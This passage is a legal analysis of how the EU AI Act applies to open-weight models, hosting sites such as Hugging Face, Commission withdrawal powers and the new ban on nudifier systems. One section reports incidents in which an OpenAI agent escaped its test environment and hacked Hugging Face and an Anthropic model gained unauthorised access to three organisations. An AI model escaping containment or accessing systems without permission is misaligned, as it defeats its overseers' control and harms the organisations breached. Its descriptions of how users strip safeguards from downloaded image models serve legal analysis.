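None of these decisions concerned a certificate, and the AI Act was not yet in force. They still weaken a purely legal answer to the second premise, because a site may remove a model over a complaint, bad publicity or a licence term even if no law makes it responsible. If officials or customers began asking for declarations of conformity, some sites might start requiring them from uploaders. Each site would decide this for itself, and their policies would probably differ.

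Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a site could judge a model: what its developer intends, how people have actually misused it, and what it could be used for. Sites can most easily judge the developer's intention, because it often appears in the model's title or card. Finding actual misuse requires information from outside the site, and predicting possible misuse takes technical expertise. The AI Act's high-risk class depends mainly on intended purpose, so a site would more easily spot an openly advertised recruitment tool than a general model that someone could misuse.

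The authors doubt that small companies can examine every model for every possible harm. They suggest standard "evidence packs", templates that would list what a person must provide when reporting a model. For an uncertified system, the pack might contain the developer's description of the system's purpose, its first release date and the reasons why no exception applies. This would help the site recognise a clear breach, though the site would still rely on the complainant's account of the facts.

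### Four acts compared

A hosting company may do several things with the same model, and its responsibilities depend on which of them it does. The table shows its most likely position for each activity, assuming the high-risk duties have taken effect.

| What the company does | Role under the AI Act | Must it check certification? | Protection under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
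| Stores weights that a user uploaded | Probably none | No | Yes, until it knows of specific illegal content |
| Hosts a user's demo application | Possibly distributor | Possibly, if the application is high-risk | Probably |
| Runs an inference service | Provider of any system it offers under its own name | It must carry out the assessment if its own system is high-risk | Probably not for its own service |
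| Mirrors a deleted model | Usually none for weights; possibly distributor for a complete system | Possibly, if the system is high-risk | Yes if a user uploaded the copy; no if the company made it on its own initiative |

A demo application on Hugging Face Spaces that lets recruiters upload CVs and see them ranked has a high-risk purpose. Its creator is the provider if the release is commercial. Hugging Face is more plausibly a distributor here than when it stores a file of weights, because it also runs the application and may charge for the hardware. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act would still protect it from having to inspect all its Spaces. A demo that only shows researchers how a ranking method works has a different purpose and might not be high-risk.

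A company that runs open models and sells access to them (an inference service) chooses those models and can switch them off. If it adds a chat page under its own brand, it is the provider of that chat system. It does not need a certificate for an ordinary chatbot, but it would need to carry out an assessment if it marketed the service for ranking job applicants.

If the company offers only an API and a customer builds the recruitment tool, the customer is the tool's provider. The company may then owe the customer the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Meyers and colleagues asked in 2025 whether model platforms could be suppliers under this article. Its list of supplied items did not include AI models then, although its exemption for open-source suppliers already did not cover general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's version of the amended text adds AI models to the list, which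 makes the duty easier to apply to a company that sells access to a model. The duty would make little sense for a site that only stores the weights, since the developer has the relevant information.

If a developer deletes its general-purpose model from Hugging Face and someone who saved the weights uploads them to another site, the new upload does not count as "placing on the market", because the term covers only the first time someone makes a model available in the EU. The uploader did not develop the model and does not become its provider, even if they rename it. The original developer remains the provider of the model it released, but no longer controls the copies. If the developer had instead deleted a complete high-risk system, someone who put their own name on a copy would become its provider under Article 25.

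The rules are less clear if the developer never released the model in the EU. The mirror might then be the first supply of the model there, but the person who uploaded it would still not have developed the model. The European Commission's guidelines include a rule for models whose developers have excluded the EU, but it applies to companies that build the model into a system, not to someone who only uploads the file.

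The Digital Services Act applies to the site that stores the mirror as it does for any other upload. A notice about one copy does not normally give a site knowledge of another copy elsewhere, so the person complaining may have to report each one. However, national courts can order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, as the Court of Justice ruled in a 2019 case about a defamatory Facebook post. A site can find exact copies of a model automatically by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Compressing the weights or converting them to another format changes the fingerprint, so this method would miss many of the versions that people share.

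## Official powers to take a model off the market

The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to take it off the market, but the AI Act does not let the Commission give that order to a website that only stores the weights. Officials have wider powers over complete AI systems, and in serious cases these powers extend to websites. The third premise, that officials can order the removal of uncertified open models, therefore holds for some applications but not for models on their own. A model does not need a certificate, so when officials act against one, it will be for some other breach.

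The Commission and the member states share enforcement, which Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

### Information requests and evaluations

Article 88 (activemind.legal, *Article 88*) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. A national authority that discovers a breach of these rules cannot itself act against the provider, but it can ask the Commission to do so if it needs this to carry out its own tasks.

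Companies that build on a model can also complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, as Article 89 provides. The software firm in the CV-ranking example could use it if the developer of its language model had not published a training summary. Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a risk across the EU.

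The AI Office can then ask the provider for the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. An open-source provider exempt from writing technical documentation can therefore still receive detailed questions. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider or its EU representative must answer.

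If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, including any access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests, and it can appoint outside experts after checking for shared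 ownership and for contracts with providers during at least the previous 12 months.

Most of these powers are unnecessary for an open-weight model, because the AI Office can download the weights and test them itself. But it would still need answers from the developer about how it chose its training data and whether it respected copyright, because testing would reveal little about either.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or corrective measures. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot delay the case by refusing to talk.

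### Article 93 requests and fines

The power to take a model off the market is in Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may request from providers "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as publishing a training summary;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
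- restricting the supply of the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Article 93 sets no separate condition for withdrawing a model. On its wording, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw an ordinary open-weight model that lacks a training summary, even if nobody considered the model dangerous. But the Commission would have to explain why withdrawal was necessary when the developer could fix the problem by publishing the summary. Withdrawal is easier to justify if the developer has already ignored a request to publish it.

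Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. If the provider refuses, Article 93 gives the Commission no power to remove the model itself or to make a website remove it.

At every stage, officials can make demands only of the model's provider. Articles 91 and 92 require the provider or its representative to supply information and access, and Article 101 allows fines only against providers. A hosting site that did not develop the model has no duty under these articles to answer questions or delete files.

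If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can accept the offer, make the commitments binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Officials must give reasons for a measure and explain how to challenge it. They must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before they take the measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

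Under the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million applies to:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly;
- refusing access for an evaluation;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, although Christoph describes a lower maximum, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures to supply information or access.

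Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the evidence, but other companies' secrets are protected. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because of these steps, a fine is likely to take many months.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings, including measures that keep a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

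A provider might challenge this power in court. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither provision mentions interim bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, so the regulation only adds a faster procedure.

### What withdrawal means for downloaded weights

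Article 93 uses "withdraw" and "recall" for models, but the Act defines both words only for AI systems. In Osborne Clarke's text, withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop the supply of a system already in the supply chain. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and is any measure that aims to return them to the provider, take them out of service or disable their use.

The table applies these definitions to models by analogy. The Commission might interpret the words differently.

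| Measure | Model available only through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider blocks some customers or countries. | The provider limits downloads from its own pages. |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model. | The provider deletes its repositories and perhaps asks other sites to delete copies. |
| Recall | The provider switches the model off for everyone. | The provider asks users to stop using the model and delete their copies. |

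Restriction is the clearest of the three powers, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" expressly includes general-purpose models. Withdrawal also makes sense for an open-weight model if it means ending the provider's own supply. It is less clear whether the provider must also seek the removal of copies that other people have uploaded elsewhere. The definition of withdrawal covers systems anywhere in the supply chain, which suggests the provider should at least contact the sites it knows are hosting copies.

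Recall is much harder to apply. Returning a file achieves nothing if the user keeps a copy, and the provider cannot remotely disable weights on someone else's computer. The provider may also be unable to withdraw permission to use the model, because some licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant copyright permission irrevocably. Article 93 does not require users to delete anything, so someone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it without breaching that article.

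Both definitions refer to measures that "aim" at a result, so a provider could comply without finding every copy. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent failures. A developer who deletes its repositories, publishes a warning and writes to the main sites hosting copies should therefore be safe from a fine, even if the model remains easy to find.

### Product-safety powers over AI systems

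National authorities have stronger powers over AI systems. Article 74 of the Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to these systems, so market surveillance authorities can inspect them, order corrections and take them off the market. Unlike the Parliament's 2023 draft, the final Act does not extend this regulation to models, so national authorities cannot use it against model weights alone.

The main procedure covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial collection of EU laws, applies it to high-risk systems that present such a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the steps:

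1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it does not, the authority orders the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline is at most 15 working days, and can be shorter.
3. If the operator does not act adequately, the authority must itself take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system in its country, withdraw it or recall it.
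4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. The period is 30 days for prohibited practices.

"Operator" includes importers and distributors as well as providers, so if a court decided that a hosting site was the distributor of an uploaded application, a national authority could directly order the site to stop supplying it.

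Article 83 sets out a separate procedure for missing certificates. If a high-risk system lacks a CE marking, a declaration of conformity or a required registration, the authority must tell the provider to fix this. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority does not have to show that the system is dangerous. This is the closest the Act comes to the removal power in the third premise, but it covers only high-risk systems and will have little use before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

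#### Orders about websites

Article 14(4)(k) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities order the removal of content about a product from an "online interface", or a clear warning to visitors, but only if they have no other effective means of eliminating a serious risk. If the order is not followed, they can require online service providers to restrict access to the interface.

This power could affect a hosting site even if the site is not a distributor, but whether it covers a repository page may depend on who uploaded the model. The regulation defines an online interface as software, such as a website or part of one, that is operated by or on behalf of a business in the supply chain and gives users access to that business's products. A repository page probably fits this definition if the uploader is a company, because the site runs the page partly for that company. It fits less well if the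 uploader is a hobbyist with no duties under the Act.

The risk must also be serious, which the regulation defines as requiring rapid intervention. A recruitment tool that systematically rejects disabled applicants might qualify, but a fair and accurate tool would not qualify just because its developer forgot the CE marking. The authority would also have to try other measures first, such as an order to the developer.

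Each member state decides whether its authority can use the power directly or must go through another public body or a court. The same dangerous application could therefore be removed quickly in one country but only after a court hearing in another.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

The Omnibus gave the AI Office many of the same powers. Under the amended Article 75(1), the Office alone supervises systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group.

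Other authorities still oversee some systems that companies build on their own models. These include AI in products regulated under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems supplied by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office supervises DeepSeek's chatbot because DeepSeek developed both the chatbot and its model. If an unrelated French company builds a chatbot on DeepSeek's weights, the French authority supervises it. Either authority may supervise an application in a public repository, depending on whether the application's developer also trained its model.

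Article 75a gives the AI Office all the powers listed in Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, so it can use the power over online content. Recital 33 of the Omnibus supports this reading. It requires the AI Office to respect the limits the new articles place on particular powers, such as inspections and fines, but lets it rely on general powers that those articles do not specify. The new articles place no special limit on removing online content.

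It is less clear whether the AI Office's powers extend to hosting sites. Article 75(1) gives the Office exclusive competence over providers, and over deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same group. It does not mention distributors or hosts. Under Article 75c, the Office can fine only operators within its competence. The Office could argue that the power over online content is useless unless it covers the website where the content appears. But if the website refused to comply, the Office would have no clear way to penalise it under the amended Act.

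National authorities could fill this gap. Article 75(1b) requires them to help the AI Office with enforcement in their territory and gives them their usual powers for that purpose. The AI Office could ask the authority in the site's home country to issue the order, though this would be harder if the site had no office in the EU.

The AI Office can put more pressure on system providers than on model providers. After sending preliminary findings and adopting a formal decision, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a system provider until it complies. For model providers, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for calculating the amount, but it gives the Commission only the power to impose fines.

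The AI Office must notify the relevant national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system in that country. A national authority can also ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents such providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new Article 75a, providers of AI systems do not have to answer a "simple request". Article 91 makes no such exception for model providers, who could be fined under Article 101 if they ignored a letter because of its title.

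Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's information requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

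In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

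Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. According to the article on 虎嗅网, one reason is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and OpenAI's model was still in internal testing. This exclusion would not apply to models with published weights, because their developers have already released them.

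On 4 December, the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ reported in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. An investigation would come well before any order to withdraw a model.

Without the full list, it is uncertain whether any of the requests concerned an open-weight model. OpenAI and Google both publish some open weights, but the reported security questions followed incidents with the companies' own agents. The copyright requests are more likely to have included developers of open models. They went especially to providers that had not joined voluntary talks or published training summaries, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Open-source developers must also publish these summaries.

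The European Commission's undated page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the powers available from August 2026, but reserves these powers for cases where compliance dialogues are not sufficient. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

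The number of cases will also depend on the AI Office's staffing. In May 2026, Christoph considered the Office significantly under-resourced. He cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources but sets no number, and it gives the Office more AI systems to supervise.

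Enforcement may also start slowly, as Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act suggests. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining its powers under that law, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office will probably concentrate on the largest providers for some time. A little-known developer who has not published a training summary is unlikely to be a priority unless someone complains or the model causes harm.

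### A developer who does not answer

Suppose a company outside the EU uploads an open-weight language model to Hugging Face in October 2026. The model is general-purpose but not in the systemic-risk class. The company has no EU representative, has not published a training summary and does not answer letters.

The missing summary is a breach in any case, and the missing representative is a breach unless the open-source exemption applies. The Commission can already enforce both duties because the model came out after August 2025.

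| Stage | What officials can do | Who receives the request or order | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The AI Office asks for the missing summary and other details. | The developer | How to contact a developer whose address is unknown |
| Evaluation | The AI Office downloads the weights and tests them. | Nobody | How to check the training data without the developer's help |
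| Corrective measures | The Commission requests a summary, then restriction or withdrawal. | The developer | What happens if the developer ignores the request |
| Fine | The Commission sends its findings, waits at least 21 days and imposes a fine. | The developer | How to collect the money outside the EU |
| Removal by the site | Officials ask the site to remove the model or send it a notice under the Digital Services Act. | The hosting site | Whether a missing summary makes the weights illegal content |

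The Commission would first have to show that the developer received its letters, or at least was negligent in missing them. The implementing regulation specifies when documents sent to the Commission count as received, but not when documents sent by the Commission do. An EU representative would solve this problem, but the open-source exemption means that some of the developers who are hardest to reach don't have to appoint one.

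Hugging Face may have the uploader's email address, but Article 91 does not require the site to hand it over. The Commission could ask for voluntary help or look for a power in another law.

A company could ignore a fine if it had no customers or property in the EU, and the model would stay online. Interim measures would not help either, because a missing summary is not an emergency and the measures, like the fine, would be addressed to the developer.

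The Commission would then have to persuade Hugging Face to delete the weights, because the AI Act alone would not let it force the site to do so. Hugging Face might agree, since keeping one obscure model is worth little to it. It could also reply that a missing summary does not make the weights illegal.

National authorities could not use the product-safety route either, because the company has uploaded a model, not an AI system. They could if the company added a complete application, for example by building a CV-ranking tool on its model in 2028 and publishing the tool as a demo on Hugging Face without a conformity assessment or a CE marking.

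The tool is a high-risk system, and the AI Office supervises it because the same company developed the tool and the model. The Office can order the company to comply or withdraw the tool, and can impose daily penalties if it refuses. If the company still does not respond, the Office can try to use the power over online content. It would need evidence that the tool creates a serious risk, for example that employers are using it and that it rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. It could then require the removal of the demo page. If this failed, it could require online services to restrict access, perhaps with help from the French authority if Hugging Face's French office was responsible for the page.

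If a different company had built the tool on the same weights, a national authority would handle the case. The authority could give the provider up to 15 working days to correct the tool, then prohibit the tool in its own country and notify the other countries. It could also order Hugging Face to stop supplying the tool if it could show that the site was a distributor.

In both versions, the order would cover the recruitment tool. The language model's weights, in their separate repository, would remain available for download.

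## The ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, a developer can break the AI Act just by releasing certain image generators, whether open or closed. In the Omnibus, the European Union amended Article 5 to prohibit systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions come closer than any other rules in the Act to making some open releases unlawful. They are unrelated to certification, since a developer has no assessment to pass before release and a CE marking would not make a prohibited system lawful.

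"Nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude picture, had been spreading for years. The problem drew the most public attention in early 2026 because of a mainstream product, the chatbot Grok on the social network X (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

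### What the two prohibitions cover

The first prohibition, Article 5(1)(ba), concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban exempts this material only if the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation. "Realistic" refers to the depiction of the person, so a credible likeness in an absurd setting still counts, while a cartoon does not. The ban also excludes nude pictures of invented adults and edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing a picture's background.

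The second, Article 5(1)(bb), uses the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It covers wholly synthetic material in which no real child appears. The only exception is for people with a defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime.

For providers, both prohibitions apply in two situations:

- generating the material is the system's intended purpose;
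- the system's design, training or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A nudifier app falls under the first. A general image generator can fall under the second even if its provider never wanted it used this way, but only if such output is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate.

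Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of producing the material. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, published on a Swedish digital-rights site, that the ban also applies to private individuals on their home computers. This probably misreads the Act, which defines deployers as people who use AI professionally. Alexandersson also points out that national criminal law may still punish private use.

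The transitional rule for older high-risk systems does not cover these prohibitions. Recital 39 of the Omnibus describes later copies of an existing high-risk system as continuing to be "placed on the market". By the same logic, each new download of a system could count as placing it on the market, even if the developer first did so in 2023, before the ban existed.

The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

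### Why an open-source licence gives no exemption

Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act, but not if they fall under Article 5, which contains the ban. A developer therefore cannot use an open-source licence as a defence to it.

Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the main explanation of the new rules, gives open releases as an example of a distribution strategy that affects what a provider can reasonably do about misuse. The legislators would have had no reason to discuss this if open-source systems were exempt.

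Some hobby projects may still fall outside the ban, because a person who shares a nudifier for fun may not have placed it on the market or put it into service. Hobbyists' high-risk tools may avoid the high-risk requirements for the same reason.

### Safeguards after a download

Recital 12 lists measures that could prevent the prohibited output. Many of them depend on the provider running the system itself. The table shows what probably happens to each when the provider publishes the whole system, including the weights, for download.

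| Safeguard in recital 12 | Effect after a download |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning (removing certain material from the training data) | Remains, because the model never learned from the material. Undoing it takes further training. |
| Refusal training | Remains at first, but users can remove it by fine-tuning. |
| Safe prompt design, prompt guardrails and output controls | Users can delete them if they are in the software around the model. |
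| Content classification and filtering | Users can switch off a separate filter. |
| Usage restrictions | The licence can forbid misuse, but the provider cannot see who obeys it. |
| Abuse detection | Lost, unless users report what they see. |
| Notice and action mechanisms | People can report a repository, but not a copy on someone's computer. |

A provider does not need every measure on the list, but those it uses must be reasonable for the specific system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Article 5 is stricter than the recital in one respect, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output and does not mention reducing its likelihood. A provider whose safeguards often fail should therefore not rely on the recital's wording.

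The word "demonstrably" makes the rule slightly more like certification, because a cautious provider will want test results on file before release. But the provider decides for itself whether the results are good enough, and it learns whether an authority agrees only if the authority investigates.

Recital 12 also requires a provider to consider how people might get around its safeguards, if the method is reasonably foreseeable and involves no "significant technical modification". This phrase also appears in Article 5, but the Omnibus does not define it. The Act's older term "substantial modification" helps little because it concerns changes to a high-risk system after its conformity assessment.

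Providers must correct misuse as well as try to prevent it. If someone reports a way around the safeguards, the provider must respond with measures that are reasonable for the system, given how it was released. A website operator can block the method for everyone the same day, but the publisher of an open system can do little about existing copies, a limit that Recital 12 seems to allow for.

The concession on release strategy applies to correction, not to the safeguards a provider needs at the outset, which must already withstand easy circumvention. The developer of an open system has fewer ways to intervene later, so it may need stronger safeguards at release than a company that keeps control of its system.

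### A general image model, with and without filtered data

Suppose a company trains an image generator on data from which it has removed nude pictures, then publishes the weights on Hugging Face with an interface, so the release is clearly an AI system. Users who ask for a nude picture of a named politician get a clothed or badly distorted figure. The release is probably lawful, because the prohibited output is neither its intended purpose nor reproducible, and the company has used the first safeguard on the list.

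The company's position is less certain if other people later add the ability that the company left out. Training the model on nude pictures looks like a significant technical modification, but a user might only download an add-on that someone else had trained and select it from a menu. If easy installation were decisive, the original release could become unlawful because of a file that a stranger published later. It makes more sense to ask how much the add-on changes the model, and newly trained weights that add a missing ability change it significantly even if they are easy to install. An authority might disagree, particularly if such add-ons were already common when the company released the model.

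Suppose the company leaves the nude pictures in the training data and relies on a filter that checks each image before the user sees it. Visitors to the company's website cannot disable the filter, but anyone who downloads the system can do so by editing a line of code, and can then generate the prohibited images. Disabling the filter is foreseeable and hardly a significant modification, so the downloadable system is probably unlawful, even though the website may be lawful with the same weights.

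The company could reply that no developer of open software can stop users from editing code, so it would be unreasonable to expect more. This defence is weak when the company could have cleaned the data. The outcome is harder to predict if the company instead trains the model to refuse such requests and users need several hours of fine-tuning to undo that training. It would depend on whether a few hours of work with widely available tools counts as significant.

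Köver takes a more relaxed view of open models and writes that anyone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified version, which counts as a new system. Article 5 contains no such rule. A person who publishes a modified system commercially under their own name would be its provider under the Act's general definition, but this does not excuse the original provider if the safeguards were too easy to remove.

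### The same weights without an interface

The result changes in both examples if the company uploads only the weights, because Article 5 prohibits certain AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. Read literally, the ban would not apply even to weights that readily produce intimate images of real people and have no safeguards.

The Act's rules on models do not fill this gap. Only providers of systemic-risk models must reduce risks, and many image models are probably too small to qualify as systemic-risk. A developer could therefore avoid the ban by releasing a model without an interface, which users can add with free software.

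An authority could reply that Article 5 refers to a system's "design, training, architecture", which are largely features of the underlying model, and that letting a developer escape the ban by deleting a web page would defeat its purpose. But according to recital 15 of the Omnibus, penalties for breaking the ban may be criminal in nature, and courts are usually reluctant to stretch the wording of a law that carries such penalties. The developer probably has the better argument for a general model, because the Act consistently distinguishes models from systems.

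A company that adds an interface to the weights and offers the result to the public cannot use this argument. It must have adequate safeguards even if the model's developer supplied none.

### An add-on that depicts one real person

People often adapt image models with LoRA files, small add-ons that change what an existing model produces. Suppose that, without an actress's consent, someone trains an add-on on photographs of her so that a general image model can reproduce her face and body, and describes it as suitable for nude pictures.

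An add-on made for undressing people in images plainly has a purpose that Article 5 prohibits. But it does even less on its own than a complete set of weights, since it needs both a base model and software to run it. Alexandersson is inconsistent on this point, writing first that it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights, and then that anyone who makes such an add-on is the provider of a prohibited system and may not share the file in the EU.

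The second statement may turn out to be right for this kind of add-on. Someone who publishes a file for a single prohibited use, knowing that users already have the other components, supplies the missing part, so a court might treat the combination as one system with an intended purpose. The same argument applies to weights whose only purpose is to rank CVs. It is stronger here because the ban aims to stop the tool from existing, while the high-risk rules aim to improve the systems they cover, but a court still might not accept it.

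If the add-on's description mentions only portraits and film scenes, its intended purpose is harmless. An authority would have to show that intimate images were a foreseeable and reproducible result. That depends on the base model, which supplies any ability to depict nudity, while the add-on supplies the likeness. With the filtered model from the first example, the add-on might produce nothing prohibited. Its author usually cannot control which base model people choose.

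Releasing such a system openly is difficult even when the person depicted consents. A performer might publish an add-on of her own likeness and invite people to make nude pictures with it. Article 5 requires consent that is specific to the generation in question, and under recital 12 the provider of such a system should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. A website could ask the performer to approve each request, but if anyone can download the file, she would have to consent in advance to pictures she had never seen, and it is doubtful that such consent is specific enough.

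### A site that stores thousands of add-ons

A site that only stores such files for their authors would not break the ban, however many it held, because Article 5 prohibits only placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. Distributors must check that high-risk systems carry the CE marking, but the new provisions give them no similar duty.

A hosting site could still have to remove these files under the Digital Services Act if they are illegal content. Illegality is easier to show for an add-on advertised for making nude pictures of a named person than for an application without a CE marking, because nobody has to work out the add-on's risk class. It also matters less here whether an add-on counts as an AI system, since national law may make the file or its intended use illegal anyway. Files with neutral descriptions are harder for the site to judge.

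If an authority classified the add-ons as systems, it could also use its product-safety power to order the removal of online content. It can use that power only where there is a serious risk. Recital 11 of the Omnibus would help it show this, because the recital describes the risk from such systems as severe.

A site that also runs a generator, where visitors choose an add-on and receive a picture, is the provider of that generator and needs adequate safeguards of its own. If it stored thousands of add-ons made to produce intimate images of real people and let visitors select them, it could hardly call such images unforeseeable. Blocking those add-ons in the generator would be an obvious first safeguard, though visitors could still download them and make the images elsewhere.

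### Victims' protection and legal risk for developers

The main argument for the ban is that victims can do little once an image exists. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, where "associated" is broad and includes traces in search results. Of the 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudifier next to their biography or portrait.

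Shultz and colleagues criticise the existing rules for taking effect only after the harm is done, relying on victims to find and report the images, and placing the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small sites. A ban on the tools avoids the first two problems. The researchers want the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to require hosts to carry out due diligence.

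Other evidence suggests that developers of open tools have not solved the problem voluntarily. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. It also reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the hotline network INHOPE, notes that generators can now create realistic child sexual abuse material without starting from a photograph of a child. Because nobody can recall a downloaded model, the developer's only good opportunity to prevent misuse is before release.

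The opposing argument is that an honest developer cannot tell in advance whether an open image model is lawful. Before the ban was adopted, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society organisation that supported banning systems without adequate safeguards, warned that the ban could reach further than intended for open-source AI. According to Köver, the organisation feared that liability for every conceivable misuse by others would paralyse free research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring only reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but it does not specify how easily a user must be able to defeat them before they count as inadequate.

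Testing is also difficult, because a developer who wants to prove that a model cannot produce child sexual abuse material may have to try to make it do so, which could itself be a crime. Recital 13 says that the exception can cover legitimate safety testing, but it depends on a defence under national law. Without the legal advice that a large company can obtain in each country, a volunteer project may not risk running the test.

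The ban may also discourage lawful models. Pictures of invented nude adults remain legal, as do artistic and medical uses. But a model that can draw realistic nude adults can often give them a real person's face, especially with an add-on. The safest course for a developer of open models is to remove all nudity from the training data, which also prevents the lawful uses. Alexandersson expects this kind of overblocking, and expects people to turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers outside the EU.

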